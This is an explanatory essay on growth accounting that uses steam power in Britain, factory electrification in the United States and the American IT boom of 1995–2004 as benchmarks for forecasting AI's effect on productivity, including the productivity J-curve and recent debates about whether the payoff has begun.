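# Steam, electricity and IT as benchmarks for AI's effect on productivity growth

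## How a technology's contribution to growth is measured, and the case of steam

Economists forecasting the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on productivity often begin with three earlier technologies: steam power in Britain, electricity in American factories, and information technology (IT, meaning computer hardware, software and communication equipment) in the United States from 1995 to 2004. All three are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, are used across the economy and lead to further inventions. If AI is another, the earlier cases may be some guide to how much it will add to growth and how long that will take. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who had worked on steam for some twenty years, made this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021).

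Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or output per worker in Crafts's figures for nineteenth-century Britain. It rises when workers have more equipment, or when the same workers and equipment produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the second gain as the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. The question about AI is chiefly about TFP, since adding more equipment per worker brings diminishing returns. TFP is a rough measure because it is a residual. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) points out that it also includes measurement error and changes in how well an economy allocates its resources.

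### The growth-accounting equation

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among capital, labour and TFP, and weights each input by its share of income. For steam, Crafts borrowed the version that Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, had built at the US Federal Reserve to find out what computers were doing for American growth. With a single new technology in place of their three types of IT capital, it reads:

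growth of labour productivity = s₀k₀ + s₁k₁ + γa₁ + φa₀

Here k₁ is the yearly growth of the new technology's equipment per worker, and k₀ is the same measure for all other capital. Each s is an income share, the fraction of national income that one type of capital earns. The term a₁ is TFP growth in the industry that makes the new equipment or supplies its services, and a₀ is TFP growth in the rest of the economy. The weights γ and φ are the gross outputs of those two sectors divided by GDP. They add up to more than one because gross output includes what firms sell to each other.

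A new technology can raise labour productivity through three of these terms. The use effect, s₁k₁, is the gain from giving workers more of the equipment. The production effect, γa₁, is the gain from making the equipment, or the service it provides, with fewer resources. Spillovers, which are part of a₀, are TFP gains in the industries that use the technology, beyond what those industries paid for, such as the gains from redesigning factories after electricity had replaced steam. a₀ also includes unrelated advances in the rest of the economy, and Crafts and Woltjer note that economists have no agreed method for separating these from spillovers.

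Income shares matter because a firm in a competitive market pays for a machine what the machine adds to output at the margin. If engines earn 2 per cent of national income, 1 per cent more engines should therefore raise output by about 0.02 per cent. Oliner and Sichel explicitly assume that businesses keep their capital near its best long-run level, so that every asset earns the same return after depreciation and other costs. A technology can therefore spread very fast and add almost nothing to growth while its income share is small. The equation cannot explain why the technology improved in the first place, and Oliner and Sichel concede that their framework is superficial in this sense.

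### Working the method through on steam engines

Crafts (2003) applied the equation to Britain between 1760 and 1910 in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, a London School of Economics working paper. Crafts (2004) revised the estimates in an *Economic Journal* article with the same title. The stationary engine, which drove mills and drained mines, is the clearest example of the arithmetic, and the two versions' estimates for it match for 1870–1910.

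Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and income from steam engines made up about 2.2 per cent of national income, a figure that Crafts inferred from the engines' share of the capital stock. Multiplying the two gives a use effect of 0.09 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

Crafts estimated the production effect from prices because no direct record exists of all the inputs and outputs of steam power. If the prices of coal, labour and capital hold steady, a horsepower can become cheaper only if supplying it takes less of them, so the fall in its real cost measures TFP growth. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower cost £8.0 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation. In constant prices, the cost fell from £7.9 to £4.0, or 1.7 per cent a year. Multiplying the £3.9 saved by the 9.659 million horsepower in use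 gives a saving of £37.67 million a year by 1910, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. That gain built up over forty years, so it comes to about 0.05 percentage points a year. Together, the two effects come to 0.14 points a year.

Economic historians call the £37.67 million a social saving, the difference between the cost of supplying something in the old way and in the new. Robert Fogel made the idea famous in 1964 with a study of American railroads. An earlier draft, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002), explains why it fits into growth accounting. As a share of GDP, the social saving equals the proportional rise in the industry's TFP times the industry's output as a share of GDP. The engine figures are consistent with this. A fall from £7.9 to £4.0 means that TFP rose by 97.5 per cent, the country's steam-power bill in 1910 was about 1.9 per cent of GDP, and the product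 of the two is again 1.84 per cent. The draft also explains that such a figure is an upper bound, because it assumes mill owners would have bought all 9.659 million horsepower even at the 1870 price, when they would surely have bought less.

### The totals, and two versions of them

Crafts made the same calculation for railways, using other historians' estimates of social savings, and in the 2004 article he also made it for steamships. The table gives contributions to British labour productivity growth in percentage points a year.

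| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total, 2003 (engines and railways) | Total, 2004 (with steamships) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The 2004 totals are the right ones for steam as a whole, especially when comparing it with electricity or IT, because they include ships as well as the engines and railways covered by the 2003 totals. With ships included, steam's contribution falls by a quarter after 1870 rather than by almost half. Crafts and Woltjer later regrouped the same estimates into longer periods and got 0.30 for 1830–70 and 0.31 for 1870–1910, which leaves no peak. The claim that steam's effect peaked in the third quarter of the century therefore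 depends on how the years are grouped. The choice of periods doesn't change the finding that steam's effect was close to zero before 1830.

The reported length of the delay also varies. Both versions put it at about 80 years after James Watt's improved engine, but the abstract of the 2004 article gives about a hundred years, and *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives nearly 100. The figures probably reflect the same estimate, measured to different points in the 1850–70 period, which began about 80 years after Watt's 1769 patent and ended about 100 years after it.

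Steam's contribution of 0.02 percentage points a year was perhaps a fifteenth of British labour productivity growth in 1800–30, which was only about 0.3 per cent a year on Crafts and Woltjer's figures. Over the three decades, steam raised output per worker by a little over half of one per cent. This is part of Crafts's answer to the old question of why productivity grew so modestly during the industrial revolution despite so many famous inventions.

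Through their use effect, stationary engines added about a tenth of a percentage point to the growth of the whole economy, but they mattered a good deal to industry, where they were used. When Crafts measures the use effect against industrial output alone, it is 0.39 points a year in 1870–1910, when industrial output per worker was growing by about 0.8 per cent a year. The 2003 version gives 0.20 points for the same quantity.

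### Why steam took so long

Water power was better value than steam for decades. In 1800, British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower, compared with 120,000 from water. Steam matched water only around 1830, when each supplied about 165,000 horsepower (160,000 in the 2003 version). According to Crafts, water remained cheaper even for most of the textile industry until the 1830s. At that point steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock.

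Early steam engines were expensive to run because they burned so much coal. The earlier Newcomen engines used about 30 lb per horsepower each hour. Watt's engine cut this to 12.5 lb, but coal use then barely improved because the engine worked at low pressure. A horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, experimented with high pressure in the early nineteenth century, and their savings are the only TFP growth that the 2004 article attributes to steam engines in those thirty years. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed dependable power, so they had little reason to copy them. High pressure became profitable in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s, and the theory that explained its advantage came after 1850. With high pressure, coal use fell to 5 lb, and by the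 early twentieth century to 2 lb. The annual cost of a horsepower fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8.0 by 1870.

Steamships depended on the same improvement, and those that burned too much coal also had to give up cargo space to carry it. As late as 1870, steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable. By the 1890s, steamers could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East, which is why their contribution appears so late in the table.

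Railways spread faster. The Liverpool and Manchester line, the first major scheme, opened in 1830, and by 1855 British railway capital equalled 30 per cent of GDP. Their use effect also depended heavily on the weight, which is railways' share of national income. Between 1830 and 1850 railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 per cent a year, but railways earned only 0.6 per cent of national income, so the use effect was 0.14 points. In the next twenty years growth fell to 5.9 per cent a year, about a quarter of the earlier rate, but the share rose to 2.1 per cent, so the use effect was nearly the same at 0.12 points.

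Steam never reached most of the economy directly. In 1870 mining and cotton textiles still accounted for almost half of all steam power, while agriculture and services other than transport used hardly any.

### What the steam estimates leave out

Growth accounting credits the railway with everything that railway capital earned, so its figures are gross contributions. But if the railway had never been invented, British investors would have put the savings they spent on track into something else and earned a return there. Fogel wanted to measure the counterfactual contribution, which is what the technology added beyond the next-best investment. In his view, capital would have earned the same normal return elsewhere, so the use effect drops out and only TFP counts.

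This makes a large difference to the early railway age. When Crafts split the 2004 totals in the 2020 paper, TFP accounted for only 0.04 of the 0.20 percentage points in 1830–50, compared with 0.21 of the 0.41 in 1850–70 and 0.16 of the 0.31 in 1870–1910. By Fogel's standard, then, steam contributed very little to growth before 1850 and took longer to have an effect than the gross figures suggest. Crafts suspected that many economists would want a figure between the TFP contribution and the gross total. TFP alone may be too low, because investors could hardly have placed sums as large as the railways absorbed elsewhere without driving down returns. The gross total may be too high, because a new technology also pushes some old equipment out of use. Nobody has estimated the intermediate figure for steam.

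Crafts also left out spillovers because he could not measure them. They were probably slight before 1850. Birmingham and Manchester had grown up on canals, so the railways did little to change where industry was located, and inventors had developed the major textile machines for other sources of power. The case for spillovers is stronger after 1850. The Corliss engine, which arrived in Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and made larger factories practical, and steamships let countries specialise more in what they did best. Including spillovers would therefore strengthen the finding that steam's effect came late.

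A social saving equals the gain in national income only if the rest of the economy is perfectly competitive. Relaxing that assumption may change the estimated size of steam's contribution, although the 2004 article judged its conclusions unlikely to be affected. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, relaxed it for the United States. They compared counties whose access to markets improved by different amounts as the railroads spread, and allowed for distortions in firms' use of inputs. A summary of their work by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts the loss without railroads at 25 per cent of American GDP in 1890, compared with 3.2 or 2.7 per cent in earlier estimates. Much of the difference comes from growth in the American population. Britain already had an extensive canal network and would not have matched that growth, so one cannot simply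 multiply the British figures by eight or nine. But the American result suggests that Crafts's totals are on the low side as a measure of steam's full effect.

Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine with twice the power at the same price counts as twice the capital. No such series exists for steam engines, so Crafts used horsepower, which measures the main thing buyers cared about but not an engine's other qualities. This difference makes IT's contribution look larger relative to steam's. Crafts estimated that quality-adjusted prices raise IT's use effect by a little under 0.1 percentage points a year and its production effect by about as much. On the estimates he used for comparison, IT contributed 0.68 points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90. Without the adjustment, the figure would be about 0.5, not far above steam's peak of 0.41.

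Even so, IT reached that level while economists were complaining that it had done nothing. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as the Solow paradox. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggested that the true paradox is why economists had expected more from IT, and sooner, since it had been quick compared with steam. Engines, railways and steamships together took until the third quarter of the nineteenth century to make up as large a share of Britain's capital stock as IT did of America's in the 1980s, when the microchip was less than thirty years old.

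## Electricity: why factories took forty years, and whether AI will show the same delay

Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s. Nearly twenty years later, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts their share at 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929. The share passed one half around 1919, and manufacturing productivity growth jumped only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first stations opened.

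The economic historian Paul David used this history to explain the Solow paradox. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), he suggested that people in 1900 might well have seen dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, "everywhere but in the economic statistics". His short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made the comparison famous. He argued that a general-purpose technology raises productivity substantially only once firms have rebuilt production around it, which takes decades because plant, skills and organization all have to change together. On this view, economists in the late 1980s were judging computers at about the stage that factory electrification had reached in 1900.

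### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from these line shafts to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

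At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts, with power from a dam upriver. This gave the mill cheap power but did not change how people worked there.

The next arrangement was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps forty workshops. Managers could stop one group while the others ran, and a factory typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But Devine reports that fuel for power usually made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so even a 25 per cent saving cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

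Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It offered little advantage as a way of supplying power, because each motor had to meet its own machine's maximum demand, and a factory often needed five to seven times the motor capacity that group drive required. The gains came from changes to the building and the flow of work. Without overhead shafts, roofs could be lighter, cranes could travel anywhere, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Factories could spread out on a single floor, and one section could close for changes while the rest kept running. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early and enthusiastic users, so they are a poor guide to the average factory, but the reported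 gains were many times larger than any possible saving on coal.

By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, so ignorance does not explain why the change took another twenty years. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. A mill designed around line shafts could take electric motors but not the new layout, and its owner had no reason to scrap it while it was serviceable. Many firms added motors to their existing equipment, and so paid for parts of both systems.

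Cheap power also came late. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year in 1892–1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the following decade and 10 per cent a year in 1912–20, as large regional utilities replaced generators in individual factories. High investment in the 1920s then gave firms the opportunity to build new plants.

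Arithmetic also helps explain why the gain came late. David points out that a cost-saving technology raises TFP growth most after adoption has passed 50 per cent. Suppose that every factory that converts needs 20 per cent less capital and labour for the same output, and that adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The number of conversions per year peaks at the halfway mark, but each conversion just after it raises TFP by a slightly larger percentage because average costs have already fallen. TFP growth therefore peaks when about 53 per cent of factories have converted. American factories passed the halfway mark around 1919, which is consistent with a late gain.

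### How much electricity added

In his 2001 paper on the Solow paradox, Crafts estimated how much unit drive contributed to growth, using much the same method as for steam. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 per cent in 1919–29. Crafts used a regression from another paper by David and Wright, which related the acceleration of TFP growth in each industry to how far that industry had adopted unit drive. The regression implied that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, half of the acceleration. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of GDP, and Crafts assumed no spillovers to the rest of the economy, so unit drive added 0.3 × 2.4, or about 0.7 percentage points a year, to growth in the whole economy.

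The other two channels were small. The use effect added 0.23 points a year, mostly from the capital of the electric utilities, and the production effect added 0.05. The total was 0.98 points a year for 1919–29, equal to almost half the growth of output per person, and 0.56 for 1899–1929. Strictly, these are contributions to output growth, not labour productivity growth, because Crafts here used the growth of capital instead of capital per worker. But electrical capital earned only about 3 per cent of national income, so the difference is a few hundredths of a point.

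Spillovers make up most of electricity's estimated contribution to growth in the 1920s. Without them, electricity contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year, less than steam's peak of 0.41, which also excludes spillovers. The claim that electricity did more for growth than steam therefore depends on the regression used to estimate spillovers, and a correlation across industries is weak evidence for so large a share of the total. Industries that built many new plants in the 1920s would have installed unit drive, but they would also have adopted assembly lines and mechanical materials handling.

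David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to electrification combined with a change in how employers hired and kept workers. The First World War and the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

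Still, the surge was broad, which suggests a common cause. TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. Capital per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 groups during the 1920s, after rising in every one of them in 1899–1909. This is what one would expect if factories were removing heavy shafting and moving materials through the plant faster.

### Did the same thing happen elsewhere?

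If electrification caused the surge, other countries should have had one when they electrified. David and Wright compared the United States with Britain and, in the 2003 version of their paper, with Japan. The table gives manufacturing TFP growth in per cent a year.

| Country | Before | During the surge | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 (1909–19) | 5.3 (1919–29) | just under 2 (1929–37) |
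| Japan | 2.2 (1908–20) | 4.3 (1920–30) | 2.2 (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6 (1873–1913) | 1.9 (1924–37) | – |

The timing supports their case. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing TFP grew faster in 1929–37 than in 1924–29. Capital per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group. The Japanese evidence is less certain, because an older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before or after.

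By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, yet TFP growth had risen by 1.3 percentage points in Britain and by about 5 in the United States. David and Wright suggest that the American gain was larger because American firms had more experience with high wages and could recruit from a growing supply of high-school graduates. Part of the American increase may also have been catch-up growth, since the First World War had probably held back the building of new factories. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity boost. Gains varied widely between countries and industries.

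If electricity was a general-purpose technology, inventors in many fields should have built on electrical patents. Petralia (2018) reports that Moser and Nicholas (2004) tested this with patents assigned to publicly traded companies in the 1920s, and rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petralia interprets this to mean that either no technology meets the theoretical criteria or the measures are wrong. Patents do seem a poor measure for factories, since much of the gain came from rearranging machines and buildings, which a firm can do without patenting anything. The five-country comparison is a more serious objection because, although it doesn't contradict the delay, it makes it hard to say how large a gain should follow.

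### Turning the delay into a forecast

David thought the history of electrification could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity must come, or when. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give the same warning, because the path depends on business and policy decisions not yet made. David did find that the two technologies spread at similar rates. The share of factory power from motors driving individual tools and machinery grew by 26.2 per cent a year in 1899–1914, and the share of computers in the services of all business equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year in 1979–97 (with the last years extrapolated). But he warned that such matches are more likely than not to be coincidence.

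American labour productivity growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 per cent in 2005–16, even as AI was improving quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) considered whether optimism about AI was misplaced, whether the statistics had missed the gains, and whether a few firms had captured the gains and wasted resources in the process. They thought it more likely that the gains were real but delayed, as they had been with electricity.

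Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also developed the idea of a productivity J-curve, which describes how the delay appears in the statistics. A firm that pays staff to redesign its work around AI is investing, much as if it had paid them to put up a building, but statisticians usually count only the building as output. In an early version of their 2019 chapter, they treat the new skills and organization as a kind of intangible capital whose value is already partly reflected in firms' market value.

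Suppose an economy sells 100 units of goods and services a year, using 100 units of capital and labour. For two years, firms move 5 per cent of their workers and equipment from ordinary production to reorganizing for AI. They then move them back, and the reorganization, which cost 10 units, earns 2 units a year.

| | Before | During each year of reorganization | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 102 |
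| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrecorded input | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Measured TFP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| True TFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured TFP falls by 5 per cent and later rises by about 7 per cent, although true TFP never changes. If AI also made the economy more efficient, true TFP would rise, but the same error would distort its measurement. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who co-wrote the paper, summarised its findings on earlier technologies in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy research organization. He wrote that the understatement could last well over a decade and that the cumulative error could reach double-digit percentages.

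The J-curve makes the forecast harder to test. Weak productivity growth can mean that AI has little effect, or that firms are making investments the statistics miss. Strong growth can come from those earlier investments or from something unrelated to AI. Distinguishing between these explanations requires separate evidence of how much firms are spending on reorganization.

Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, had earlier compared labour productivity in the electrification and IT eras more directly. The patterns were similar, including a slowdown at about the same stage as that of 2004–12. Growth picked up again after the earlier slowdown, which suggested that a general-purpose technology can raise productivity in more than one wave and that the gains from IT need not have ended with the IT boom. In *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, slides for a 2018 conference, Syverson compared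 1890–1940 with 1970–2020, a shift of eighty years. This alignment is reasonable, since Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of the electricity era to 1894 and of the IT era to 1971, a gap of 77 years.

The overlay has been a poor guide to timing. An eighty-year shift lines up 2004–12 with 1924–32, so the second acceleration should have come in the 2010s. Labour productivity instead grew by about 1.5 per cent a year throughout that decade. Factory electrification may also explain little of the second wave in the 1930s, because TFP growth in American manufacturing had by then dropped below 2 per cent a year. Syverson's earlier era included the internal combustion engine as well as electricity, and the second wave came partly during recovery from the Depression.

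### Has the payoff begun?

American productivity growth has since improved. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the payoff phase of the J-curve had begun. Syverson's August essay is more cautious. Leaving aside the rise and fall during the pandemic, he puts labour productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 per cent a year, an increase of 0.7 points. Over a decade, that increase would make GDP per person about 7 per cent higher, but it is smaller than the 1 to 1.5 points he gives for past booms from general-purpose technologies.

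The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. It began a few months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which may explain why it began then. AI could have contributed later, since investment in it was large enough by 2025 to show clearly in the national figures.

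Syverson also checked whether productivity had improved more in the sectors that use AI most. He compared the change in each sector's contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. The relationship was positive, but too weak to rule out chance. Much of the weakness came from retail, which improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson concedes that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is risky with so few to compare.

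According to the figures in Syverson's Economic Innovation Group essay, the faster productivity growth has lasted from mid-2022 into 2026, though it is still well below the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. He argues that the longer it continues, the more plausible it becomes that AI is an important cause. Brynjolfsson and Syverson both accept the J-curve but differ over where the United States now is on it. Syverson thinks it is too early to know with much precision.

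### Why the delay might be shorter this time

The history of electrification gives some reason to expect a shorter delay with AI. American factories waited more than thirty years for cheap power from regional utilities, whereas most firms can use AI through computers and networks they already have, without waiting for an old building to wear out. Countries that electrified later also went faster, because they could copy methods that Americans had worked out by trial and error. In Japan, small weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to electric power looms, with no steam engine to replace, and by 1930 the conversion of Japanese factories was more complete than that of American ones. New companies may have a similar advantage with AI because they have no old procedures to replace. Electricity's delay of about forty years was also shorter than steam's, which lasted eighty to a hundred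 years.

AI can reach workers sooner because the network it needs is already installed, but equipment was only part of the reason factories took so long to benefit from electricity. Syverson's essay says that companies "cannot simply plug and play AI" and have to train workers, restructure their organizations and design new processes. Personal computers are a discouraging precedent. David describes how firms in the 1980s bought them quickly but often used them as terminals for the old mainframes, while the organization of work changed little. He compares this to group drive, where firms added electric motors to a system of shafts and belts without rearranging the factory.

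If the need to reorganize is delaying productivity gains, the gains should appear first in firms that have changed how they work, not in those that have only bought AI. Syverson's comparison of sectors cannot separate the two groups because it measures adoption only as the share of firms that use AI at all.

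## The American IT boom of 1995–2004, and forecasts that give AI a boost of the same size

Paul David attributed the Solow paradox to the time firms needed to reorganize around computers. In 1994 Oliner and Sichel offered a simpler explanation, that American businesses still owned too few computers to make much difference. They estimated that computer hardware added 0.21 percentage points a year to output growth in 1980–92, about 9 per cent of the total, according to *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007).

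In 1991–95 the stock of hardware in the nonfarm business sector (private firms outside farming) grew by about 17 per cent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of the sector's income. Multiplying the two gives the contribution of hardware use to annual output growth, about a quarter of a percentage point. In 1996–99 the stock grew by 36 per cent a year and hardware's share of income reached 1.8 per cent, so the contribution rose to about 0.6 points.

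Nobody observes what computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it by assuming that every asset earns the same net return, about 4 per cent in 1997. A personal computer lost about 30 per cent of its value a year to depreciation and another 34 per cent to falling prices, so $100 worth of computers had to bring in $68 a year to cover those losses and earn the 4 per cent return. This high gross return gives computers a much larger weight than their share of the capital stock. The estimate assumes that firms bought computers sensibly. If firms had wasted their money, the method would still attribute $68 to the computers, and the loss would appear as lower TFP.

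Other assumptions give very different answers. For 1996–98, Oliner and Sichel estimated that hardware contributed 0.58 points a year to output growth. Their Federal Reserve colleague Karl Whelan got 0.82 because he assumed that a computer stays fully productive until its owner scraps it. Another colleague, Michael Kiley, subtracted the effect of the disruption when firms install new computers, and got minus 0.27 for 1985–98. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the temporary disruption, since computer systems need support and training long after installation.

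### How much of the boom came from IT

American labour productivity grew 1.05 points a year faster in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. In their 2000 paper, Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.46 points of the increase to the use of IT and 0.26 to more efficient production of computers, including the chips inside them, which together make up about two-thirds of the increase. They counted only the 60 per cent of semiconductor output that went into computers, and adding the rest brings IT's share to nearly four-fifths. Jorgenson and colleagues report that in Oliner and Sichel's 2002 update, IT more than accounted for the acceleration between 1991–95 and 1996–2001.

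IT accounts for a smaller share of productivity growth in a longer record. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, extended the accounts for nonfarm business to 2012. The first row of the table is in per cent a year, and the other rows are contributions in percentage points.

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
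| Use of IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Production of IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total IT contribution | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| TFP in the rest of the sector | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Labour productivity growth rose by 1.50 percentage points in 1995. About half of the increase came from IT, whose contribution rose by 0.73 points, and the rest came from TFP growth in the rest of the sector, which rose by 0.77 points. After 2004 both fell to slightly below their pre-boom levels. By coincidence, IT's total contribution during the boom was also 1.50 points a year, but that total includes the 0.77 points a year that IT was already adding before the boom.

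IT's contribution to American productivity growth fell after 2004 partly because factories moved abroad. By 2012, the share of American business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and semiconductors was over 70 per cent below its 2000 peak. When an overseas factory learns to make chips more cheaply, American firms can buy cheaper equipment, but the productivity gain in chipmaking counts towards the other country's growth.

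### Was the other half a spillover?

Jorgenson, a Harvard economist who had built growth accounts for decades, and Kevin Stiroh estimated the contribution of computer hardware in 1996–98 at 0.36 points, about three-fifths of Oliner and Sichel's figure. Their estimate was lower because they used a broader measure of the economy and assumed that new equipment starts to produce only after a year. The broader measure includes the services that people get from their own homes, cars and appliances, so business computers have a smaller weight in it.

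Even so, Jorgenson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the late 1990s. Labour productivity growth in the private economy rose from 1.49 per cent a year in 1973–95 to 2.70 per cent in 1995–2000. TFP growth in the industries that produce IT accounted for 0.34 percentage points of the increase and investment in IT across the economy for 0.61, together almost 80 per cent of it. TFP growth outside IT production added 0.28 points.

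IT investment collapsed with the dot-com crash after 2000, but labour productivity growth rose again, to 3.09 per cent in 2000–05. IT explained only 24 per cent of the increase from the 1973–95 rate. Much of the rest was TFP growth in industries that do not make IT. Another part came from a rise in non-IT capital per hour worked, which happened because hours fell, not because firms invested more. Extending the accounts to 2004 therefore lowers IT's share of the acceleration from about four-fifths to a half.

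The late TFP gains could be a delayed result of IT, as firms learned to use what they had bought in the 1990s. Jorgenson and colleagues cite Susanto Basu and John Fernald, who found evidence for this in the relationship between TFP growth and earlier growth in IT capital. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh compared industries in *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007) and found less support for it. IT capital was linked to changes in industries' productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. Industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the following years, which suggests that firms were cutting costs under pressure.

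Oliner and colleagues also estimated firms' unrecorded investment in things like organization and training. Including it raised estimated productivity growth in 1995–2000 and lowered it afterwards, as the productivity J-curve would predict. It also made the step-up in TFP growth after 2000 smaller, so some of that step-up may have been a gain from the 1990s that the official figures recorded late. None of this evidence settles how much of the 0.90 points was a spillover from IT, and counting all of it rather than none doubles the estimated size of the boom.

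### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in 1999 that the improvement in productivity growth came entirely from computer manufacturing. Oliner and Sichel reproduce the calculation with his updated data. Computer makers produced 1.5 per cent of nonfarm business output in 1995–99, and their labour productivity grew by 35.1 per cent a year, so they contributed 0.53 percentage points to annual productivity growth. In 1972–95 they had produced 0.9 per cent of output, with productivity growth of 25.1 per cent a year, and contributed 0.23 points. Their contribution therefore rose by 0.3 points. After removing the effects of the business cycle and of changes in how statisticians measured prices, Gordon estimated that underlying productivity growth had also risen by about 0.3 points, which left no gain to attribute to the firms that used computers.

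Oliner and Sichel had almost the same figure for computer makers, 0.26 points. They disagreed with Gordon about how much of the remaining acceleration was cyclical, though they did not try to separate trend from cycle. After the national accounts were revised in October 1999, Gordon changed his estimate of the underlying acceleration to 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points for something other than making computers.

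In 2000 Gordon still found no spillovers to the rest of the economy. Jorgenson and colleagues replied that standard theory does not require any. If technical progress makes computers cheaper, they argued, there should be TFP gains where firms make computers and capital deepening where firms use them. By 2004 Gordon was arguing instead that the late 1990s had combined several events that would not recur, including the invention of the Internet and the rush to replace equipment before the year 2000. His later argument holds up better. Byrne and colleagues accept that IT's contribution after 2004 supports him, although they thought a second wave was possible because chips were still improving quickly.

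### Forecasts made during the boom

Forecasters missed the start of the boom as well as its end. In January 1997 the US Congressional Budget Office expected labour productivity to grow by 1.2 per cent a year over the next decade. The official statistics gave it little reason to expect more. According to Jorgenson and colleagues, productivity growth in 1996 was first estimated at 0.8 per cent, then revised to 1.9 per cent a year later and to 2.7 per cent by 2007. By January 2001, when the boom was clear in the data, the Budget Office had raised its ten-year forecast to 2.7 per cent a year.

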